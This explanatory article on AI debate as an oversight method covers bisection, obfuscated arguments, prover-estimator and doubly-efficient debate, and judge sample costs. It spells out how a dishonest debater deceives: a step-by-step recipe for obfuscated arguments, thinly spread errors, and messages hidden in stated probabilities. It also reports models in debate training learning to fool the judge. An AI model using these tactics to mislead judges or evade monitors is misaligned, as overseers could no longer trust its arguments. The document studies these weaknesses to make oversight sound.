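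Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on models whose weights had been compressed to four bits, which a server might do secretly to save money. Within 300 tokens (words or parts of words), a random compressed run looked more suspicious than a random honest one over 99.9% of the time. The method works well against cheating that affects the whole text, but a server that changes only a few near-ties would be much harder to catch. Cankaya similarly objects that statistical checks can make hidden messages shorter but can't rule them out.

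### An opponent who can rerun everything

Xia and colleagues' audit shows that a judge without Bob can miss errors. The server seals its training records, and then an auditor picks some steps and replays them. Ten random checks have only a 5% chance of hitting one wrong step out of 200. The auditor can concentrate on steps with unusual records, but this helps only with some kinds of cheating. In tests on a model with 7 billion weights, the steps that looked most unusual included 9 of 15 where the server had changed the learning rate, but only 1 of 15 where it had skipped the update. In Verde, an honest opponent always leads the judge to the error, but this requires a second full training run.

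Someone has to pay for that run, and in Yao and colleagues' design the server puts down a deposit, which it loses if a challenge succeeds. If cheating is caught only 5% of the time, then under their formula the penalty must be more than 20 times what the server saved by cheating. Arun and colleagues warn that servers may collude or share a fault, for example because they rent machines in the same data centre. If both servers return the same wrong model, no dispute arises.

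So the method works in practice for exact software. *Refereed Learning* reports that one of Canetti and colleagues' protocols is used commercially, with competing parties who have a financial reason to tell the truth. But it notes that such protocols are meant for fully specified, deterministic computations whose inputs the judge can read in full, and that AI debate has very different methods and goals.

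The judge in Verde compares hashes and sometimes multiplies matrices, so these systems don't show how well a person would decide a narrow question under pressure from two skilled debaters. They also don't test whether training produces good debaters, because the servers follow a fixed procedure. An honest server in Verde can find any wrong step because it has the correct trace to compare with, but a debater who suspects a mistake somewhere in a long argument usually has no equivalent.

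## When neither debater can find the wrong step

Bisection works only if Bob can tell which half of Alice's claim is false. When the dispute is about a long argument in words, he may be sure the conclusion is wrong but not know where the mistake is. Barnes and colleagues call this the long computation problem, and they ran into it in one of their physics debates.

The question was whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. Beth Barnes, playing both debaters, believed that without friction it had to, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she cited Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure. This suggested that the pressure was higher in one pipe and that its water would go further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong, but she couldn't point to the flaw.

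Barnes and colleagues wanted each verdict to depend on one very small claim, rather than have the judge compare the two whole arguments and perhaps prefer the one about perpetual motion because it was simpler. They thought this was more likely to work in fields that the judge doesn't understand. But under their rules an argument stood unless the opponent could show a flaw in it, so a dishonest debater could avoid losing by making an argument too long or confusing for either side to check.

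### Knowing that there is an error but not where

In a more formal example from Barnes and colleagues, Alice claims that no string of binary digits has a certain property. She divides the possible strings into two groups and says neither group contains a string with the property. Bob has a sound argument that such a string exists, but he doesn't know which one it is, so he can't tell which group to dispute.

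SHA-256 collisions fit this pattern because they must exist, but nobody has published one. Suppose Alice falsely claims that no two different 257-bit strings have the same 256-bit hash. She splits the possible pairs in half, Bob picks a half to dispute, and they repeat this until one pair is left. The judge hashes both strings and almost certainly gets two different results, so Alice wins.

If Bob picks halves at random, he ends at a random *leaf*, a claim at the bottom of the debate that the judge can check directly. If one leaf out of 2²⁰ is false, he reaches it about once in a million debates and needs about 727,000 debates for an even chance of reaching it at least once.

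A liar can also spread an error thinly on purpose. In another example from Barnes and colleagues, the debaters can count exactly how many numbers in a short block have some property, but can only estimate the count for most longer ranges. Suppose they know the true total for a range of 1,024 blocks, and Alice claims a total that is 8 too high. She estimates the count in each half, works out how far the two estimates fall short of her total, and adds half of the shortfall to each. On average, her claim for each half is now 4 too high, which is too small an error for Bob's estimates to reveal.

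Each further split halves the excess. In the first three rounds Bob is unlikely to choose badly, because both halves are too high. After that, the excess is about 1, and in each of the remaining seven rounds he has to guess which half contains it, so he ends at a false count about once in 128 debates. In the dispute over primes, the same game worked because a fast method gave him the exact count for every range.

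### Obfuscated arguments

A year later, Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an argument like the one in the Bernoulli debate for every physics question they had been studying. They call this an *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong, but only a few of its many steps are faulty, and neither debater knows which.

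Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. Testing whether a number is prime is much easier than finding its factors. For example, if p is any prime except 2, then 2^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 is not prime, although the calculation doesn't show that it is 7 times 13. A more reliable test of the same sort shows that RSA-2048 is not prime.

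Even if a primality test shows that a number is composite, Alice can still claim that it has no nontrivial factors, arguing that there are none below some number X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if he could always tell which, he could factor the number. He can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and Alice can say the same about his proof that the primality test works. Any step the judge checks in his proof will be right, and so will almost any step in hers.

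Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would succeed, because Bob might convince the judge that errors in his proof would be much easier to find than factors. They worry more about arguments in ordinary language, for which they give a recipe:

1. Start from the answer you have to defend.
2. Choose a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say.
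3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
4. Defend the subclaim in the same way, and so on.

After many repetitions, the debater has either reached a true claim or assumed enough false ones to defend almost anything. Each false claim seemed about as likely to be true as false, so even the debater who chose them doesn't know which ones are false.

Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two of them, and each had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument done. The debaters' widest disagreement about a claim at the bottom of the argument was between about 100% and 96% confidence. In a chain of 30 independent steps, the chance that every step is right is 74% if each is 99% likely to be right, but only 29% if each is 96% likely. It is unreasonable to expect a judge to tell 99% from 96% in an unfamiliar field.

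Asking a debater for the reasoning that led to its answer doesn't help much. Experts often rely on intuitions built up over many cases, and an argument that spells everything out for a layperson may look nothing like their own thinking. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find any fatal flaw. The argument must therefore be fairly short, or robust enough that it takes many errors to overturn it.

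### Only debating what the honest side can run

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid the problem by restricting the computations that debaters can argue about. In doubly-efficient debate, everyone agrees on the procedure in advance, and the honest side must be able to carry it out in polynomial time. Bob then has the true trace to compare with Alice's. If the question is whether RSA-2048 is prime and the agreed procedure is a primality test, Alice can't switch to a search for factors. To defend a wrong answer, she has to misreport a step of the test, and Bob will find it.

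But somebody has to break the task into steps that a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the same work, gives the example of reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, with instructions to search the literature, discard studies with clear flaws, keep randomised trials that lasted at least six weeks, and combine their results statistically. A model can follow these instructions by predicting what an expert would say about each study, much as the debaters predict the lawyer's answers in the contract review.

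The model may also have learned a shortcut from its training data that it can't easily justify in this way. A justification in steps that a person can check might be as long as the whole data set. In theory, the human version of a computation need only be polynomially longer than the model's, but that can still be far too long. If the model takes a million steps and the human version takes the square of that, the trace has a trillion steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, for the pull request, the coding model would have to explain in full how and why every piece of the code works.

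Even when the trace is short enough, Bob has to run the computation correctly himself. If he is a language model that works through the procedure in words and gets each step right 99.9% of the time, he has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. If he makes a mistake before the step where Alice lies, comparing their states leads the judge to Bob's mistake instead of Alice's lie. A rounding difference between two GPUs can misdirect the judge in the same way.

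Alice could try to shorten the trace by writing out only the disputed part. Suppose the model's version has 1,000 steps, each of which expands into 1,000 steps that a person can check. Alice writes out the model's version, Bob names one step, and she expands only that one, so she writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. But Bob can choose the right step only if he can tell which of the 1,000 is false, so Alice can again use an obfuscated argument.

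*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes an attempt to rescue this idea. Bob multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If she wrongly says that it doesn't, he shows the factor, which proves that she claims to know things she doesn't. Bob therefore has to make up a problem that looks like the original but whose answer he knows. For some problems based on hash functions, that is as hard as solving the original. Alice could also just say that she doesn't know. Replying to a comment that pointed this out, the team admit that they can't make the protocol work, because they don't know how to define when two problems are similar enough for her answer to count against her.

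### Asking Bob for probabilities instead

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed *prover-estimator debate*, in which Bob doesn't have to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to find a mistake in his estimates. If neither debater knows where her argument goes wrong, Bob wins.

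At the start, Alice answers the question and Bob estimates how likely the answer "yes" is to be right. She gets a small initial reward if a random draw with Bob's probability agrees with her answer. A round then goes like this:

1. Alice says whether Bob's estimate p for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates the probability of each subclaim in turn. After each estimate, a random draw with that probability marks the subclaim true or false, and he can take this into account in his later estimates.
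4. An agreed rule combines these answers into an answer for the whole claim, which counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. If Alice said that p was too low, she receives the answer minus p. If she said that it was too high, she receives p minus the answer. What she gains, Bob loses.
5. Alice picks a subclaim for the next round, where Bob has to stand by his estimate for it.

In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draws. The stakes grow each round, by a factor of 80 under one reasonable choice of settings, so a late win outweighs all earlier losses. If Bob gives false estimates, he must either contradict himself or have a false estimate compared with the human judgement, and an honest Alice can collect her reward at that point.

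Suppose Alice breaks a false claim into 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which one. Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. Alice has to pick one and will almost certainly pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by one percentage point. If she does the same in the next round, his error shrinks to one in ten thousand. Obfuscation used to protect Alice, but now it keeps her from gaining anything because she can't identify the false subclaim either.

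#### Which arguments an honest Alice can win

The protocol is harder on an honest Alice, because Bob can lower all his estimates a little. She needs a *stable* argument, in which shifting each subclaim's probability by less than a small amount ε shifts the probability of the whole claim by less than some fraction of ε (one half in the main theorem).

A majority vote can meet this condition. Suppose a claim rests on the majority of nine studies. If all nine support it, Bob can lower the probability that each study supports it from 100% to 90%, and the claim still comes out true 99.9% of the time. If only five support it, the same change to those five makes the claim come out true only 59% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare stability to the sensitivity analysis in a scientific review, where researchers leave out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes.

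The plain trace of a program is never stable, because a stretch is right only if both of its halves are. Suppose Alice's claim about 2²⁰ steps is true, but Bob gives it only a 50% chance. He can stay consistent by giving each half 71%, each quarter 84%, and so on. When the debate reaches a single step, his estimate is 99.99993%, so he loses almost nothing when the human judges it, even though his first estimate was badly wrong. Alice gains almost nothing for defending the truth. For an exact program that Bob can rerun, ordinary bisection works better.

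Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to make an argument stable by replacing each human judgement with a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence. But asking the judge questions can't establish that the evidence is independent. For example, nine studies that all used the same flawed data set would look independent. Wrongly assuming independence can make a false claim look well supported, whereas an unstable argument without the vote only makes an honest Alice lose.

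#### What the theorem promises

The main theorem compares Alice's average payoffs, where n is the length of the question:

honest Alice: at least (1 − ε)/n;  any Alice: at most Pr[her answer is right]/n + η

The first bound holds on nearly all questions, whatever Bob does, if Alice can answer every subclaim in a stable argument. The second holds on average over questions, against a well-chosen Bob, even if Alice's arguments are unstable and her subclaims are too hard for anyone to answer. Bob can make η arbitrarily small by doing more work. Honest and dishonest play differ by only about 1/n, but roughly n debates are enough to detect the difference. It would take about n² debates if Bob had to choose subclaims at random in an argument of length n².

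The well-chosen Bob is the weak point. To prove that he exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with arbitrary estimates and look for a pattern that lets Alice tell them apart from the truth. They use that pattern to correct the estimates, then repeat. This takes only a limited number of corrections, which keeps Bob small compared with Alice. But each correction uses the true answers, which can take exponential time to find, so nobody can run this procedure in practice.

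Bob is also "small" only in a relative sense, because his size contains a factor of 2^(2q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor doesn't grow with the length of the question, but for ε = 0.1 and an argument of length n², the theorem's formula gives q = 12,800, leaving aside an unspecified constant, which makes the factor 2^25,600. The result is good evidence that obfuscation doesn't have to defeat debate in principle, but little evidence of what a real Bob would need.

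### Measuring how well an argument can hide a mistake

Li and colleagues give Bob a strategy he can carry out. As before, Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, but now she also says which of them are true. Bob can object that her argument depends too much on a few of these answers, and if he is right, she loses. If he doesn't object, he picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues with that one.

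The measure he uses is called *fractional block sensitivity*. A *block* is any set of Alice's answers that would change the conclusion if all of them were wrong. Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that every block has a total weight of at least 1, while keeping the sum of the weights as small as possible. That sum is the sensitivity, ρ. Finding it is a standard optimisation problem called a linear program.

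Bob then picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she answered wrongly form a block, so their weights add up to at least 1, out of a total of ρ. Bob therefore has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one of them, even if he doesn't know which they are.

Suppose a claim counts as true if at least five of nine studies support it:

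| Studies that Alice says support the claim | False answers needed to overturn it | Weight of each supporting study | Sensitivity ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 1/3 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 4 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 9 | 5 | 1/5 | 1.8 |

If the claim instead required all nine studies to support it, one false answer would overturn it and ρ would be 9.

If the sensitivity is at most ρ in each of d rounds, Bob has at least a 1 in ρᵈ chance of catching a false claim in a single debate. Suppose there are five rounds with nine subclaims each, and ρ is 3. The full argument has 59,049 leaves, but Bob's chance in a single debate is at least 1 in 243. If the debate is repeated 1,117 times, he catches a false claim with 99% probability. In general, about ρᵈ log n repetitions make it very unlikely that an error will escape on a question of length n.

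This is no improvement for a plain trace. When Alice claims that both halves are right, an error in either half is enough to make her wrong, so ρ is 2, and 20 rounds of halving require about 2²⁰ debates. Likewise, if one bad passage out of 10,000 makes a contract unacceptable and Bob can't recognise it, he has to try about 10,000 passages.

Li and colleagues prove that no other protocol can do much better if its only access to human judgement is through answers to questions. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the judge needs on the order of ρᵈ human answers to decide reliably, even if the judge can see the whole argument and an honest Bob helps. The proof assumes that each leaf is a different question. A better protocol would have to use some knowledge of how people reach their judgements.

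The protocol covers the same arguments as prover-estimator debate but gives a stronger guarantee, in which a single strategy for Bob works against every Alice. It also seems much easier to use, because Bob only needs to understand how the argument fits together. However, many repetitions may still be too expensive if the leaves require a human expert, and an honest Alice has to find an argument with enough redundancy.

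### What debate training has achieved so far

Real debaters are limited and unreliable, so it matters whether training makes them better at exposing errors. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) claims to be the first demonstration that training models to debate makes judges more accurate. An earlier attempt by Radhakrishnan (2023) found no significant increase.

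More recent work tests whether debate produces better answers as well as better verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe experiments in which a Google DeepMind team trained models on competition mathematics. Alice proposes a solution, Bob criticises it, and a language model judges whether it is correct. The verdict serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. The judge doesn't see the correct answers, but the researchers used them to measure Alice's accuracy.

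When Alice trained without an opponent, she learned to fool the judge. Her rewards kept rising, but her accuracy soon peaked and then fell. When she trained against Bob, her accuracy rose to a higher level and stayed there. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy from training with the judge alone and the best from training with the correct answers. If those two were 60% and 80%, for example, debate would have reached 69%.

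Bob learned to fool the judge too. He pointed out specific mistakes, but he also wrote in bold and capital letters and insisted that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic flaw. In preliminary runs without a limit on the length of his visible criticism, this made Alice's accuracy collapse. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think he has an advantage because he sees her solution before he writes. They don't mind if he lies, since they keep only Alice's first answer after training, but they worry that limiting his output may also suppress some valid objections.

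These results are encouraging for debate as a training method, but they don't test the protocols against obfuscation. Alice wrote out a whole solution to a competition problem and the judge saw the full exchange, so nobody had to narrow down an argument that was too long to read.

It is also unclear how much the later rounds contribute. *When does debate help a weak judge?* tests debates on code, logic and mathematics in which the critic may agree or disagree with the proposed solution. The judge did just as well after seeing only the solution and the critic's opening speech as after a debate with rebuttals. Bisection, by contrast, relies entirely on the later rounds to narrow the dispute to a single step.

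Researchers have tried at least once to train models on prover-estimator debate itself. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe theirs as the first complete trial of the protocol with reinforcement learning. They used reasoning tasks with long texts and checkable answers, and they report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

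## Simulations that involve chance

Many simulations contain random events. A model of an epidemic uses random numbers to determine who infects whom, and the astronomer might give each planet a small random nudge at every step to represent passing comets. The same state can then lead to many different next states, and a dishonest Alice can choose the one that suits her. Irving and colleagues described this problem in 2018 and left it open.

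Suppose a random walk starts at 0 and takes 10,000 steps, each of which adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability. The final position is 0 on average, with a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100, so about 95% of walks end within 200 of the start. Alice reports that every step of her walk went up and that it ended at 10,000, which has a probability of less than 1 in 10³⁰¹⁰.

Bob still can't beat Alice with bisection. Whichever halves he names, he ends at a step such as "from 6,203 to 6,204", which a fair coin produces half the time. The judge can't reject the trace for being improbable, because every sequence of 10,000 ups and downs is equally improbable. Alice rarely needs such an extreme lie anyway. If the question is whether the walk ends above zero, she can report that it ends at 60, which is an ordinary result.

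### Seeds, telltale statistics and rival runs

One remedy is to specify the program's random seed in the question, which makes the simulation deterministic again, so bisection works. Alice must not choose the seed herself, because she could try a few million and submit one that gives a one-in-a-million result.

This works well for debaters who can rerun the program exactly. Irving and colleagues doubt that AI debaters could learn to play this way, especially if the simulation is chaotic. A debater may know that such a walk usually ends within 200 of zero without knowing where the walk from a particular seed stands after 5,000 steps. A seed also can't determine what a lawyer will say or what an instrument will read.

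Bob could instead look for a statistic that reveals Alice's cheating. In her walk, 10,000 steps went up instead of the expected 5,000, give or take 100. But Irving and colleagues don't expect such a statistic to exist in every case, and the logistic map shows why. If each step also adds a random error of up to one millionth, Alice can draw all the errors honestly and then alter one near the end to get the result she wants, much as she exploited the judge's tolerance before. The altered error is within the normal range, so no statistic will distinguish it from the others.

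Bob could also present a rival run that is just as plausible step by step but ends somewhere else, such as at −10,000. This shows the judge that a single run can't settle the question. But a dishonest Bob can do the same to an honest Alice. If she reports a typical walk that ends at 36, he can answer with one that ends at 10,000, and the judge can't tell who drew their steps fairly.

### A coin that neither debater controls

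In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve part of the problem by having Alice state probabilities instead of outcomes. She no longer claims that a run ended in a certain state. She claims that a randomised computation answers "yes" with a probability of at least 2/3, and the protocol assumes that the true probability is either above 2/3 or below 1/3. The trace contains one bit per step, and each step has its own round:

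1. Alice states the probability p that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits that this step depends on.
2. Alice asks a separate copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a separate copy of Alice for another. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part of the sum, which mathematicians call addition mod 1.
3. The next bit is 1 if the result is at most p, and 0 otherwise.
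4. Bob may stop the run if he thinks that Alice has broken the rules.

If Bob stops the run, the judge repeats the disputed step many times from the same earlier bits and counts how often it gives a 1. Alice loses if this frequency differs from p by more than a set tolerance, and otherwise she wins. If Bob never stops the run, the last bit of the trace decides the debate.

In the walk, a 1 could mean a step up. Suppose Alice states 0.5 and the copies supply 0.83 and 0.41. The sum is 1.24, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.24, which is below 0.5, so the walk goes up. If Alice's copy supplied 0.83 every time, the walk would go up whenever Bob's number was between 0.17 and 0.67, still half the time. The sum is random as long as one of the numbers is random and neither depends on the other, which is why they come from separate copies. If Alice could see Bob's 0.41 first, she could choose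 a number that sends the walk up.

To reach 10,000 under these rules, Alice would have to state probabilities close to 1. Bob could then stop the run at the first step, and the judge would toss the coin repeatedly and find that it comes up heads half the time. A single step up isn't evidence of cheating, but repeated trials can show that a stated probability is wrong.

However, the protocol does not bisect the dispute, because there is no definite midpoint to argue about. The debaters go through the whole run one step at a time. A run of a trillion steps therefore takes a trillion rounds, though the judge still looks at only one step.

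A simulation whose noise has a known distribution doesn't need the full protocol. If the rule specifies a fair coin, any stated probability other than 0.5 is a mistake, and the judge can see that without tossing it. The debaters could also use the addition in move 2 to create a seed that neither of them chose, and then bisect the resulting run. The full protocol is for steps whose probabilities nobody can derive, such as whether a lawyer will approve a passage.

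### How small errors add up

A judge who estimates a probability from samples has to allow for sampling error, and Alice can exploit this. Suppose the question is whether the 10,000-step walk ends above 50, which happens about 31% of the time. At every step, Alice states the probability of moving up as 0.5025 instead of 0.5. Each step then adds 0.005 on average, so the average final position moves from 0 to 50, and the chance of ending above 50 rises to about 50%. The judge would need to notice an error of a quarter of a percentage point to catch her.

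Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit how sensitive the computation may be. A computation M is *K-Lipschitz* at an oracle O if, for every other oracle O′ and every input x,

|Pr[M with O says yes] − Pr[M with O′ says yes]| ≤ K × (the largest change in the probability of any one answer)

So if no answer's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final "yes" changes by at most K percentage points.

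Suppose a machine tosses 10,000 different coins, picks one at random and reports how it landed. Its chance of reporting heads is the average of the coins' chances of landing heads. If each coin's chance changes by at most 0.01, the average also changes by at most 0.01, so K = 1 however many coins there are.

A machine that reports whether the 10,000-step walk ends above zero is much more sensitive. If the chance of a step up rises by 0.01, from 0.50 to 0.51, the average final position moves from 0 to 200, which is two standard deviations. The chance of ending above zero then rises from about 0.50 to 0.98, which is 48 times the change in the chance of a step up. For very small changes the factor is about 80. In general, K is about 0.8·√T for a walk of T steps, because the shift in the average grows in proportion to T while the random spread grows only with √T.

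Some computations are even worse. The contract with 10,000 passages fails if a lawyer rejects any of them. Suppose the lawyer is certain to approve every passage. If the lawyer instead rejected each one with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the contract would fail 63% of the time. For still smaller changes, the ratio of the change in the contract's chance of failing to the change in the lawyer's chance of rejecting each passage approaches 10,000, so K equals the number of passages. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that K never has to be larger than some fixed multiple of T, and contract review, their own motivating example, comes close to that worst case.

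If five lawyers decide each passage by majority vote and make their mistakes independently, the contract fails only when at least three of them are wrong about the same passage, and K falls from 10,000 to about 31. Redundancy did little for this contract when Chen and colleagues tried to do without Bob, because they measure robustness by how many answers an adversary has to change. The Lipschitz condition instead requires a lie to shift every answer's probability only slightly, and a majority vote suppresses small errors well. This condition resembles the stability condition in the later prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

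### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 6.2 in the 2023 paper covers any K-Lipschitz computation of T steps with oracle queries of length l. An honest debater needs O(K²T log T) time, and the judge needs O(K² + l log T) time and O(K²) oracle queries. Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 if her claim is true and at most 2/5 if it is false. If the honest side wins 60% of the time, the majority verdict of about 130 debates is right 99% of the time.

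The K² comes from the number of samples the judge needs. If a computation magnifies errors by a factor of K, the judge has to detect errors of around 1/K. The error in an estimate from N samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so N has to be around K². But the judge could run the whole computation once without any debaters, using at most T oracle queries, and be right at least two thirds of the time. The theorem therefore helps only when K is much smaller than √T, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out. For the walk, K² is about 0.64·T, so the theorem doesn't help.

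The proof sets d = 150K, rounded up, and treats errors of less than 1/d in the stated probabilities as harmless, because they change the chance of a final "yes" by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150.

Suppose first that Alice's claim is true. At each step, she estimates the probability from 192·d²·ln(100T) samples, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each estimate has at most a 1 in 50T chance of being off by 1/(8d) or more, so the chance that this happens anywhere in the run is at most 2%. If Bob lets the run finish, it ends in "yes" with a probability of at least 2/3 − 1/150. If he stops it, the judge's own estimate is within 1/(8d) of the truth at least 98% of the time. When both estimates are that accurate, they differ by less than the tolerance of 1/(4d), and Alice wins. Stopping an honest run is therefore worse for Bob than letting it continue. Allowing for all the possible failures,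 Alice wins with a probability of at least (2/3 − 1/150) × (49/50)², which is about 63%.

Now suppose her claim is false. Bob makes his own estimate at every step and stops the run if Alice's number differs from his by 1/(2d) or more. If she is off by 3/(4d) or more, he almost certainly stops the run, and the judge then rejects her number at least 98% of the time. If she is off by less than that, Bob may let the run continue, but her errors are too small to raise the chance of "yes" by more than 1/150. Adding 6 percentage points for cases where Bob or the judge draws unlucky samples gives 1/3 + 1/150 + 6% = 40%.

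The same bounds hold if Alice first has to come up with a solution. In the review of studies on caffeine and learning, for example, the researcher could just ask the question, and Alice would write a plan for answering it and justify each step. The computation under debate would first check these justifications and then carry out the plan. This computation also has to be K-Lipschitz.

### The version checked by computer

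Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote the theorem and its proof in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They say they did this mainly to learn Lean. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, the message announcing the code, Irving (2023) calls the theorem "fairly simple" and the paper a "baby step".

According to the summary of the code, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the code proves the protocol correct and counts oracle queries, but not other running time or memory. The formal theorem is slightly stronger than the paper's because it assumes the Lipschitz condition only at the disputed input, whereas the paper assumes it at all inputs. The random numbers come from an outside source instead of from copies of the debaters.

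The order of moves also differs. In Irving's code, Bob accepts or rejects Alice's probability before anyone draws the next bit, while in the paper he can wait to see the bit. Waiting would let a dishonest Bob stop the run whenever a bit goes against him, but it wouldn't help him, because an honest Alice's probability is close to the truth and the judge will almost always confirm it.

The code also seems to close a gap in the printed version that arises when a computation makes the same oracle query many times. Suppose a machine tosses one coin 10,000 times and outputs "yes" if the first half contains at least 26 more heads than the second. With a fair coin, this happens about 31% of the time. Changing the coin's bias affects both halves equally, so by the paper's definition K is at most 1, and the largest harmless error is 1/150. But Alice states a new probability at every step, so she can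 state 0.5025 throughout the first half and 0.4975 throughout the second. This raises the chance of "yes" to about 50%, well above the 40% that the theorem allows. Bob won't stop her, because he tolerates differences of up to 1/300.

To rule this out, the definition has to treat the same question asked at different steps as different questions. K is then about 77 for this machine. In Irving's code, Alice, Bob and the judge all receive the whole trace so far at each step, which has the same effect if the oracle receives it too.

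### Twenty million samples

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the judge's work only up to a constant factor, but their protocol includes the numbers needed to calculate it. If Bob stops the run, the judge draws 192·d²·ln 100 samples. For K = 1, d is 150, so the judge needs 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million samples, regardless of the run's length. If each sample is a lawyer's answer that takes one minute, collecting them all takes about 38 years of continuous work.

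The figures below are arithmetic from the same formula, using the values of K worked out above.

| Computation | K | Samples the judge needs | Oracle queries to run it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 10,000 coins and report one at random | 1 | 20 million | 10,000 |
| Review 10,000 passages, five lawyers each | 31 | 19 billion | 50,000 |
| Report whether a 10,000-step walk ends above zero | 80 | 127 billion | 10,000 |
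| Review 10,000 passages, one lawyer each | 10,000 | 2 quadrillion | 10,000 |

In all four cases, the judge would do far less work without the debate. Even with K = 1, the protocol as printed saves oracle queries only if the computation makes more than 20 million of them.

These numbers could be lower. The paper warns that the constants in the Lean version differ from the printed ones and tells readers to trust the Lean version if in doubt. The printed margins are also very generous. Irving says all that matters about the success probabilities is that they are above 1/2. Suppose d is 15K instead of 150K, and the proof uses the sharper bound on sampling error from Holland and colleagues. For K = 1, the judge then needs about 33,000 samples, and the honest side still wins at least 54% of the time. Making the majority verdict 99% reliable takes about 840 debates instead of 130, but the total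 number of samples is still about ninety times smaller.

The debaters must also be very precise. With the printed constants and K = 1, the tolerance is one sixth of a percentage point. If Alice says that 75% of people would find a flaw in one of the caffeine studies, and the judge's sample gives 74.8%, she loses. She and Bob have to predict human opinion this accurately at every step, which seems well beyond a language model's ability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether debaters could succeed with an oracle that is only approximately right.

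The theorem also assumes that repeated answers are independent. Asking one lawyer the same question a thousand times doesn't provide a thousand independent samples, and the same concern applies to repeated measurements with one instrument. Sampling also doesn't correct a mistake that most people share. If 80% of lawyers misread a clause, taking more samples only gives a more accurate estimate of that 80%.

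### Messages hidden in the probabilities

The hidden messages that Holland and colleagues described in September 2026 depend on the same tolerance for small errors. Suppose the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and Alice also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage, which nobody asked about. She adds a small amount Δ to every probability she states to convey "yes", or subtracts it to convey "no".

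They prove that if Δ is below 1/(16d), her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation outputs yes. For K = 1, the limit is 1/2,400, so she could report a fair coin as 50.04% or 49.96%. An honest Bob will hardly ever stop her, and if he does, the judge will probably side with her.

A reader of the trace can recover the message by counting the ones. The bits follow the probabilities Alice states, so there will be slightly too many ones or slightly too few. Holland and colleagues prove that the information she conveys grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until the message is complete, although their discussion gives ΔT. The proof assumes that every step has a probability between 1% and 99%.

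For a fair coin with Δ = 1/2,400, a reader who counts the ones will guess the message correctly 53% of the time after 10,000 steps and 98% of the time after 5.76 million. The leak is therefore negligible in short runs. But the printed protocol saves the judge work only on runs with more than 20 million oracle queries, and in runs that long the reader will almost always guess correctly.

Alice's hidden message matters only if someone reads the trace. Holland and colleagues assume that the judge sees all of it when Bob doesn't stop the run, but the protocol is meant to spare the judge that much reading. A judge who looks only at the last bit would learn very little. The concern is more realistic for people who keep whole traces for auditing or later use, a case Holland and colleagues also mention. If Bob does stop the run, a single number can be enough to carry the message, because Alice can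 hide it in the last digits of the probability she stated.

An honest trace can also reveal information nobody asked for. In another of their examples, a program looks at random places in a list until it finds a marked entry. If three quarters of the marked entries are in one half of the list, the program will return an entry from that half three quarters of the time. Every answer is correct, but it is also evidence about which half has more marked entries.

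As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob object to a *drift*, meaning that Alice's numbers over the last W rounds lean in one direction. The judge samples all W steps and adds up the differences, so random errors partly cancel while a constant bias accumulates. This detects a bias of 1/(d√W) or more. They state that an honest Alice still wins a true claim at least 60% of the time, while an Alice with such a bias wins less than 1% of the time.

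To catch a bias of 1/(16d), the largest that Holland and colleagues' first result covers, W must be 256, and by their formula the judge then needs about 11 billion samples when K = 1. Alice could also add Δ in some rounds and subtract it in others, following a pattern that the reader knows, so that the differences cancel within each window. Holland and colleagues claim only to limit the strategy they studied, not to keep all hidden messages out of the trace.

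## Physical experiments as disputed steps

Sometimes the last disputed step is a measurement, and the judge has to take a reading instead of consulting a human expert. The protocol in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper covers this case without changes, because its oracle can stand for "responses from nature" as well as for human judgement. If Bob disputes a reading, the judge repeats the measurement, and Alice loses if the results don't fit the probability she stated.

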